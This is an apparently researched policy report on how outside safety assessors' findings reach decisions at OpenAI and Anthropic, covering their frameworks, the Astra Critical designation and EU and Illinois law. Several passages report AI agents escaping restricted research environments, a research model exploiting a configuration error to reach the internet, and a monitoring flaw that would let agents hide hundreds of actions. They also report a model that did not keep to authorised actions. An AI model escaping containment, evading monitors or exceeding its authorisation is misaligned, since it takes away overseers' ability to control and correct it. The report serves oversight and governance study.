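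The attestation rule seems defensible, at least while Apollo can report refusals. Employees can be wrong or out of date, and an assessor who published their remarks unchecked would publish some rumours. A formal attestation is also better evidence than a remark, because the company has to answer for it if it is false.

The approved list is harder to defend on the same grounds, because it controls what Apollo hears in the first place. Informal conversation is probably the easiest way to discover a structural weakness. For example, someone might mention that she assumed another team was handling a problem, and the assessor, who has just talked to that team, knows that it isn't. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that interviews help assessors find their blind spots. An assessor can't put the right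 people on a list of candidates until it knows what those blind spots are.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Von Arx argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. She says that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz also concludes that the terms do not meet the pledge, and notes that former OpenAI safety researchers find them unacceptable. He still welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible, the questions are worth investigating and nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

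He is suspicious of how OpenAI presented it. The announcement cites the company's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary statement that six AI companies signed in late September, but not Altman's pledge of 12 September. The accord is much easier to satisfy. According to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which a company can do without giving anyone an employee's access.

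OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that it will share what it learns to help establish good practice. It added that assessors can ask to talk to employees outside the approved list and have a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally.

It is true that there was no standard for assessors' access, but that explains little about why it was limited. By November there were several public proposals, including the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Charnock and colleagues published in September through GovAI, a research organisation. Both ask for access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work. Altman also had no standard to go by when he promised employee-like access. A more plausible reason for the limits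 is the fear that assessors will carry proprietary information to competitors, which CNA attributes to AI companies generally.

Charnock and colleagues take this fear seriously because assessors on site are likely to come across sensitive material by accident. They suggest supervising and vetting the assessors, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off the premises, and having them agree to a cooling-off period before working for a competitor. Most of these precautions would leave an assessor free to choose whom to talk to. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that a developer provide any further information an assessor requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, in which case it should tell the assessor the reason.

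Outsiders can check the promise of deeper access against the next agreements. Apollo's pilot ends after four months, and OpenAI calls the four agreements a first phase. If the next ones still have an approved list and no access to Slack, the critics will have been right.

### Four ways to escalate a finding

Even with full access, an assessor could complete only the first of the four steps, detection. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published about seven weeks before the agreements, warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions about development. The current state of the science makes the findings easier to discount. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in the report KPBS carried, that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.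 A manager who doesn't want to delay a launch can raise this objection, sometimes correctly, against almost any finding.

Charnock and colleagues list four options for what happens when a finding is serious or the developer has not dealt with it. Each has an advantage the others lack.

With **no formal procedure**, the assessor tells whoever it is working with and relies on them to act. This is quick, and staff may speak more freely to someone who has no duty to report upwards. It works well when the person who hears about a weakness wants to fix it and can, as seems to have happened with the bug that Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. But a finding that would delay a launch is likely to go no further than someone who can't order a delay.

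Escalating a finding to **a named senior employee** responsible for safety makes one person accountable for it. This person knows the systems and can assign engineers. But she is part of management and may share its interest in launching on time. She may also lack the power to act, like the head of safety in the invented company, unless the job comes with more authority.

**An independent oversight body**, such as the board, can overrule managers and has less at stake in any single launch date than they do. Charnock and colleagues mention OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as possible examples. However, members of these bodies depend on others to explain technical findings, and managers may make a finding sound milder when they explain it. This is why the AI Evaluator Forum asks for prompt, unfiltered communication. If a committee's next meeting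 is scheduled for after the launch, it needs a way to meet sooner.

The developer's managers have no authority over **a government body**, which can compel a response if the law gives it that power. Without such powers or technical staff, it can do little more than read the report. The prospect of government involvement also affects what assessors get to see. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may worry about embedded assessments uncovering improprieties that create legal risks, and a company that California has just sued has more reason than most to worry. If it expects findings to reach a regulator, it may negotiate a narrower scope at the start.

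Charnock and colleagues recommend combining these routes. A senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, concerns that the company's governance has failed to address would go to a government body. The scheme needs deadlines, because a concern becomes "unresolved" only when a deadline passes. If the launch is two weeks away and the senior employee has a month to consider the finding, nobody will escalate it in time.

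They also propose that the developer publish a follow-up report stating which recommendations it intends to adopt and how, and then report periodically on its progress. The assessor would publish its own detailed reports at least quarterly, listing recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed. Readers could compare the two documents to see which recommendations on the assessor's list were missing from the developer's plan, and so had been refused or at least delayed. If the developer also had to give its reasons for each refusal, this would be a comply-or-explain rule.

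Under a rule of this kind, OpenAI could still choose not to act on Apollo's findings, but someone at the company would have to explain why in writing and give reasons they could defend in public. The rule would work only if the assessor made recommendations. Apollo describes its two reports as containing methods, conclusions and limitations, and OpenAI could accept a conclusion in full without committing itself to any change.

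No party to the autumn agreements appears to have announced a duty to respond. The answers to the six questions below cover Charnock and colleagues' proposal and the two agreements with the clearest public terms, or the clearest gaps in those terms.

| Question | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI and Apollo | The proposal by Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the finding? | Anthropic, by a route that it had not settled in September. | OpenAI, which may ask for redactions, and then the public. | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body for serious or unresolved concerns, and eventually a government body. |
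| Who must answer it, and by when? | Apparently nobody. | Apollo's disclosure terms set no duty to answer and no deadline. | The developer, in a published follow-up report that the senior employee would oversee. |
| Who may refuse, and on what grounds? | Anthropic, apparently without giving reasons. | OpenAI may withhold data on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property. It may also decline to attest, and Apollo can disclose that. | The developer may deny information for a specific reason that it shares with the assessor. Its follow-up report would show which recommendations it adopts. |
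| Who can stop the activity? | Anthropic. | OpenAI. | The developer. The assessor can only report and escalate. |
| Who checks the repair? | Accenture could, if Anthropic asks it to. | Apollo could for four months, within its agreed scope. | Assessors who stay on continuously and test whether the repairs still work. |
| Who outside learns of it? | Anthropic expects evaluators to inform the public, in a form not yet fixed. | The public, through two reports with possible redactions. | The public, through detailed reports at least every quarter. |

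## How OpenAI and Anthropic decide on their own models

Suppose Apollo disproves one of the claims it is testing at OpenAI by showing that the company's monitors often miss the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Under OpenAI's published rules, this finding would not automatically stop anything. An internal committee would consider it as evidence and make a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates would decide. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and one other member of staff make the decision together. Either company's board can intervene, but most decisions do not need its approval.

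### From a test result to a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, *High* for models that significantly increase an existing danger and *Critical* for models that create an unprecedented one. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

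A test result passes through five stages:

1. Before a launch, staff run automated tests and compare the scores with levels, set in advance, at which the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the results in a report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a deeper investigation, such as red-teaming by experts.
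3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends launching, testing further or strengthening the safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or the person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

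OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The chief executive or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and chooses whom to reappoint. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* said the one-year terms balance continuity with fresh perspectives. The terms also give members who want to be reappointed a reason not to obstruct the person who makes that decision. In the three lines model, the group would be in the second line.

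On paper the board is stronger. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The directors also have an unusual duty to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), this was one of the conditions on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure. A director who follows this rule cannot simply weigh a danger against lost revenue. But the committee has to learn of the danger first, and the framework does not list any findings that managers must bring to it.

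Outside findings can enter the process at the second or third stage, mostly at OpenAI's discretion. The company will have outsiders test a model or its safeguards if it thinks a launch warrants this and suitable testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask for an independent opinion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to meet legal requirements, likewise says only that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts.

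The *Preparedness Framework* has one rule that resembles a duty to respond to findings OpenAI did not ask for. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. Apollo's finding about the monitors would probably count as such evidence. However, OpenAI decides whether the evidence is reasonable, the rule has no deadline, and the review could end with the chief executive accepting the extra risk.

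Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. This is close to risk acceptance as defined earlier, and an assessor who could read the document would know which findings should reopen the decision.

### From a risk report to a decision at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is organised around a *Risk Report*. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Its experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and trusted outsiders usually comment.

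The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's directors.

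The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible, because every company in a race can make this argument and it nearly always favours carrying on.

Anthropic may launch several models between two reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic determines that a model used only by its staff is riskier, the analysis is due within 30 days of that determination, by which time staff are already using the model.

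Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. A model crosses this very high threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request a review of any Risk Report and made the choice of reviewers subject to the trust's approval.

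These reviewers would see a report with almost no redactions and could publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic would send them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and would ask for public comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore arrive 37 days after the directors received the report, and even longer after the chief executive approved it. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the outside review before the board's. The reviewers would also recommend ways to reduce risk, but the policy does not oblige anyone to respond.

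An employee who shows that Anthropic skipped a step in its policy has a clearer route to the board than an outside assessor who shows that a model is dangerous. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic must promptly notify the board of any report that it substantiates and that involves a material safety risk.

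| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the finding? | The Safety Advisory Group, if the finding is part of the evidence on a model or its safeguards. | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, if it is available before they approve a Risk Report. Formal reviewers publish their comments later. |
| Who must answer it, and by when? | OpenAI must review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing. It has no deadline. | Nobody has to answer a reviewer's recommendations. |
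| Who may refuse, and on what grounds? | The chief executive or his designee may reject a recommendation and accept the remaining risk. | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Risk Report must explain why the benefits justify the risks. |
| Who can stop the activity? | The chief executive or his designee, and the board. The Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the trust can withhold approval when marginal risk is important to the case. |
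| Who checks the repair? | The Safety Advisory Group, using evidence from staff and any outsiders that OpenAI invites. | Anthropic, which reports changes in its safeguards in the next Risk Report. |
| Who outside learns of it? | The public gets test results and the reasoning for major launches, with possible redactions. | The public gets a redacted Risk Report, and the reviewers' comments if there was a public review. |

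### Deciding before the finding

All these people decide after a finding has arrived, when a launch may be close. Both companies have tried to make part of the decision earlier, through what Anthropic (2026) calls conditional or *if-then commitments*. Like Campos and colleagues' pairs of thresholds, these require a specified safeguard once a model reaches a specified capability.

The advantage of setting the threshold in advance is that the people who set it don't yet know which launch it will delay. When an assessment later produces a finding, the company only has to establish whether the model has crossed the threshold. An outside assessor can help more easily with that factual question than with one about commercial priorities.

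Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was based on this principle, and Anthropic credits it with some success. To comply with the policy, its staff developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated the corresponding set of safeguards in May 2025. The commitment was not rigid, however. Under an earlier version of the policy, if the required safeguards were not ready, the company had to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

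The basic weakness of such a commitment is that the company can withdraw it. Anthropic had pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies do not.

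Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards, Anthropic will match those safeguards, and delay if it has to. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when the temptation to skip a safeguard is greatest. Anthropic clarified in April that it may still pause in that situation, but it has not promised to.

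Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- **Competition.** If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.
- **Unclear thresholds.** Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials might settle the question, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.
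- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security capable of stopping the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need government help.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to put more weight on competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, which would have defeated the purpose.

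Unclear thresholds are the most serious problem for anyone who hopes to use such commitments elsewhere, because an if-then rule does little if nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. Anthropic had already been using a partial solution, which was to apply the safeguards whenever it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. That works while the safeguards aren't too burdensome, but the argument from competition matters most when they are. Anthropic still states in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and the others do not, has not arisen, so it withdrew the pledge in anticipation of that situation.

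Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and will now rely on arguments that it itself finds reasonable. He still prefers an open withdrawal to a silent breach or a quiet change just before a launch. One benefit of the new Risk Reports, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is that they let Anthropic signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptable even when it decides to proceed. A regulator could use such a signal, but it would not slow Anthropic down.

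People also disagree about how firm the old pledge was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The post also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that the policy was more binding than that. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding.

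Today the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the rules, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This should stop a manager from rewriting a rule alone just before a launch, but it offers less protection when the whole leadership wants the rule changed.

### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply a commitment it had made in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires it to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text does not contain that standard, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The commitment therefore described in detail when it would apply but not which safeguards it required, and OpenAI would have to specify them while development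 of a valuable model was on hold.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a coming model, Astra, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. It announced this the next day. OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

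Slowing development is milder than halting it, but it may still have been consistent with the rule, because OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical and the halt ends once the company has specified its standard. OpenAI itself judged whether Astra was Critical and whether the standard had been specified.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the preliminary evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning for models OpenAI meant to deploy, and the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Twelve days after concluding that the strictest rule in its *Preparedness Framework*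 might apply, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Around the same time, OpenAI reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), the source for this claim, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, OpenAI changed both the rules and the people who had applied them while it was deciding about Astra.

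On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model as Critical, the first to reach that level. OpenAI released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. Most users did not get full access, as the title of Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) indicates. The safeguards also interrupt work that looks like misuse or unauthorised behaviour by the model. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user may have to review the action. If a customer's own software is calling the model, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

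Four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. The episode looks like a partial success for advance commitments, because the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to slow down, add safeguards and tell the public. But outsiders can't easily judge whether the safeguards were good enough for a Critical model, because OpenAI set the standard after it had the model.

It is also hard to tell how OpenAI made the decision internally. Under the framework, Altman or his designee decides, so one of them presumably did so on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major launches but not the group's advice, though employees may request a summary of that advice. The public might not find out if the leadership overruled the group.

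### The September pause and its end

The next pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, escaped from some of the environments and reached the live internet.

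After fixing the flaws and tightening its network restrictions, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, which matters because these models are unusually good at exploiting weaknesses.

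On 23 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had restarted training more than three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published their summer review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so the public had only OpenAI's statement as evidence of the repairs when it learned of the restart.

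Between the pause and the restart of training, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The restart of training did not reverse the decision about the release.

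The two reports on the September pause attribute it to OpenAI as a company, and neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board. The reasons for each decision are clearer. OpenAI was responding to its own evaluations of Astra, to an attack on another company, to an escape during training and to its own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. As far as the public accounts show, no outside assessor's finding started any of these pauses or delays, although outsiders may have influenced what OpenAI did during them.

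### How twelve frameworks scored

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their decisions than most of their competitors. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each developer and criterion, they gave a percentage score, quoted the passages that supported it and suggested improvements. They then weighted the criteria and combined the scores within four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

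The median score was 20% on governance and 18% overall. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. On the criterion for having an executive in charge of risk, Anthropic scored 75% for describing its Responsible Scaling Officer in detail, three other companies scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

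Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copies the best existing practice on every criterion. For governance, the ceiling was 75%, 55 percentage points above the median and the largest gap in any of the four areas. Developers could apparently improve their governance a good deal by copying one another, without waiting for new science.

The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues' framework, and three people worked on both the framework and the scoring, so a developer with a different but reasonable approach could score badly. The study also scored whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. It predates Anthropic's rewrite and everything that happened to Astra.

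Its observations about wording are more reliable than any single number. Most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Several measure their risk against that of competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

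### An internal auditor who reports to the board

Internal audit, one of the missing functions, would give the board a source of information other than the managers it oversees. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would propose an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. The auditors would report their results directly to the board, so managers could dispute a finding but could not keep it from the directors.

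Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels at which auditors could work, and each has a different price.

An audit of the model examines its dangerous capabilities and whether its safeguards work. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the evidence goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. The audit also needs scarce specialists and can delay a launch.

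An audit of **the systems around the model** covers access controls, records and monitoring. These change more slowly, and ordinary security auditors already have many of the skills needed. At the invented company from the first section, this kind of audit would have been the most likely to find the second cluster.

A **governance** audit examines who can approve a launch, override a safeguard or escalate a concern. It is the cheapest type of audit and its results stay valid longest, but it does not directly constrain any technical system. At OpenAI, such an audit could have established whether anyone had specified a Critical standard before work on Astra continued, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, and who accepted the remaining risk.

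The company also has to choose who does the audit. Using its own employees exposes fewer secrets, but outsiders are more credible because their careers don't depend on the company. Gomez and colleagues favour an employed chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. More access to technical information improves the audit but makes a leak more damaging.

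Deciding how often to audit is also difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company that audited once a year could release three between audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better but would take more time from the engineers and safety staff who answer the auditors' questions. Since governance changes more slowly than models, a company could reasonably audit it less often.

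Independence may be the hardest part. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett's (2024) warning that it is difficult to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Reporting to the board helps only if the directors are willing to confront the chief executive.

This proposal overlaps with an outside review that Anthropic already commissions about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review does not cover substantive outcomes, so it could confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved a Risk Report without checking whether the report's conclusions were right. An internal audit at all three levels could examine both procedures and outcomes.

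## What frontier AI laws require after an audit

An internal auditor at OpenAI or Anthropic would work under rules that the company wrote and could change, which it cannot do with a law. Legislators in the EU, Illinois, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and in September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. None of these appears to require a developer to fix a serious weakness by a set date because an outside assessor reported it. EU law comes closest. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand a fix and fine a developer that refuses, but it does not require the Commission to do either.

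### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets rules for general-purpose models, with stricter rules for those that pose a *systemic risk*, in practice the most capable ones. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks to the EU as a whole. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office.

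Suppose an assessor reports that a developer's safeguards against cyberattacks do not work. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, the official online text of the relevant parts of the Act, the finding could lead to a repair in four stages:

1. **Alert.** A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk.
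2. **Evaluation.** The AI Office may evaluate the model, or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. They can get access to the model itself, including its source code. The AI Office does not have to wait for an alert.
3. **Request for measures.** The Commission may request the developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
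4. **Fine.** If the developer intentionally or negligently fails to comply, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's "request" is effectively a demand, because a developer that doesn't comply can face a fine of this size. But the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount.

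The drawback for an assessor is that every stage is optional. If the Commission decides that a finding doesn't merit its attention, the developer receives no demand. An outside report alone is also not enough for the Commission to order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, because the Commission's own evaluation must first have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the text attaches no such condition to restricting or withdrawing a model, though the Commission would presumably want an evaluation before taking such a drastic step.

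The AI Office can also hold a structured dialogue with the developer before the Commission requests anything. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer legally binding and close the case. This addresses the main weakness of the if-then commitments in the previous section. Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because it had made it only to itself. If a developer promised to monitor a second cluster by March and the Commission made that promise binding, the developer could not drop it just because a competitor was catching up.

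In practice, a finding will probably lead first to a private conversation. The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and may use its formal powers if these are not enough. Companies may be franker in such a dialogue than in a formal proceeding, but outsiders will learn little from it about whether anyone acted on the finding.

### What the Code of Practice adds

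The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Three parts of the Code's safety chapter bear on what happens to a finding.

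First, signatories must have qualified, independent **outside evaluators** assess a model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. Signatories include any available reports from outside evaluators in the documentation they give the AI Office, so the regulator receives the findings without anyone at the company having to decide to escalate them.

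The second is **responsibility**. Signatories must divide the work of managing systemic risk among a supervisory board or similar independent body, executives, operational teams, and any internal and external assurance providers. This division is close to the three lines model. The requirement makes the board responsible for oversight but sets no deadline for considering an adverse report.

The third is about **acceptance**. Before going ahead with a model, a signatory must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria it set in advance. If it is not, the signatory must reduce the risk and, if necessary, hold back or withdraw the model. Unlike the first two, this creates a duty to act on a finding, but only if the signatory concludes that the finding makes the risk unacceptable. An assessor that disagrees with the signatory's conclusion can say so publicly, if its contract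 allows, or hope that the AI Office shares its view.

The Code is voluntary, but the Commission has to take commitments under it into account when it sets a fine.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of receiving its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. In one set, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In another, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluations, and how they monitor models already on the market.

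OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn closer scrutiny because of the summer's incidents. Both had reportedly volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays this from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) without having verified it. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had since corrected their practices, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

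The last of these questions is about repairs, which OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research expressly excluded. The Commission can ask about repairs because it does not need OpenAI's consent to the scope of its inquiry.

The Commission does need to know that something has happened. Developers must report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both done so. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. An assessor with good access could tell the Commission things that the developer is unable to report.

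Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. So the Commission has apparently not conducted a formal evaluation, requested measures or imposed a fine under these rules.

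A case against either company would test how far the Act reaches. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it does not apply to a model still in testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources go further and suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

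The answer matters for audits because much of what METR and Redwood examined in 2026 was testing and internal use. On the official's reading, the Commission could act on a badly isolated test environment only after a model had escaped from it. An assessor's warning about the isolation before the escape would have had no legal effect.

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

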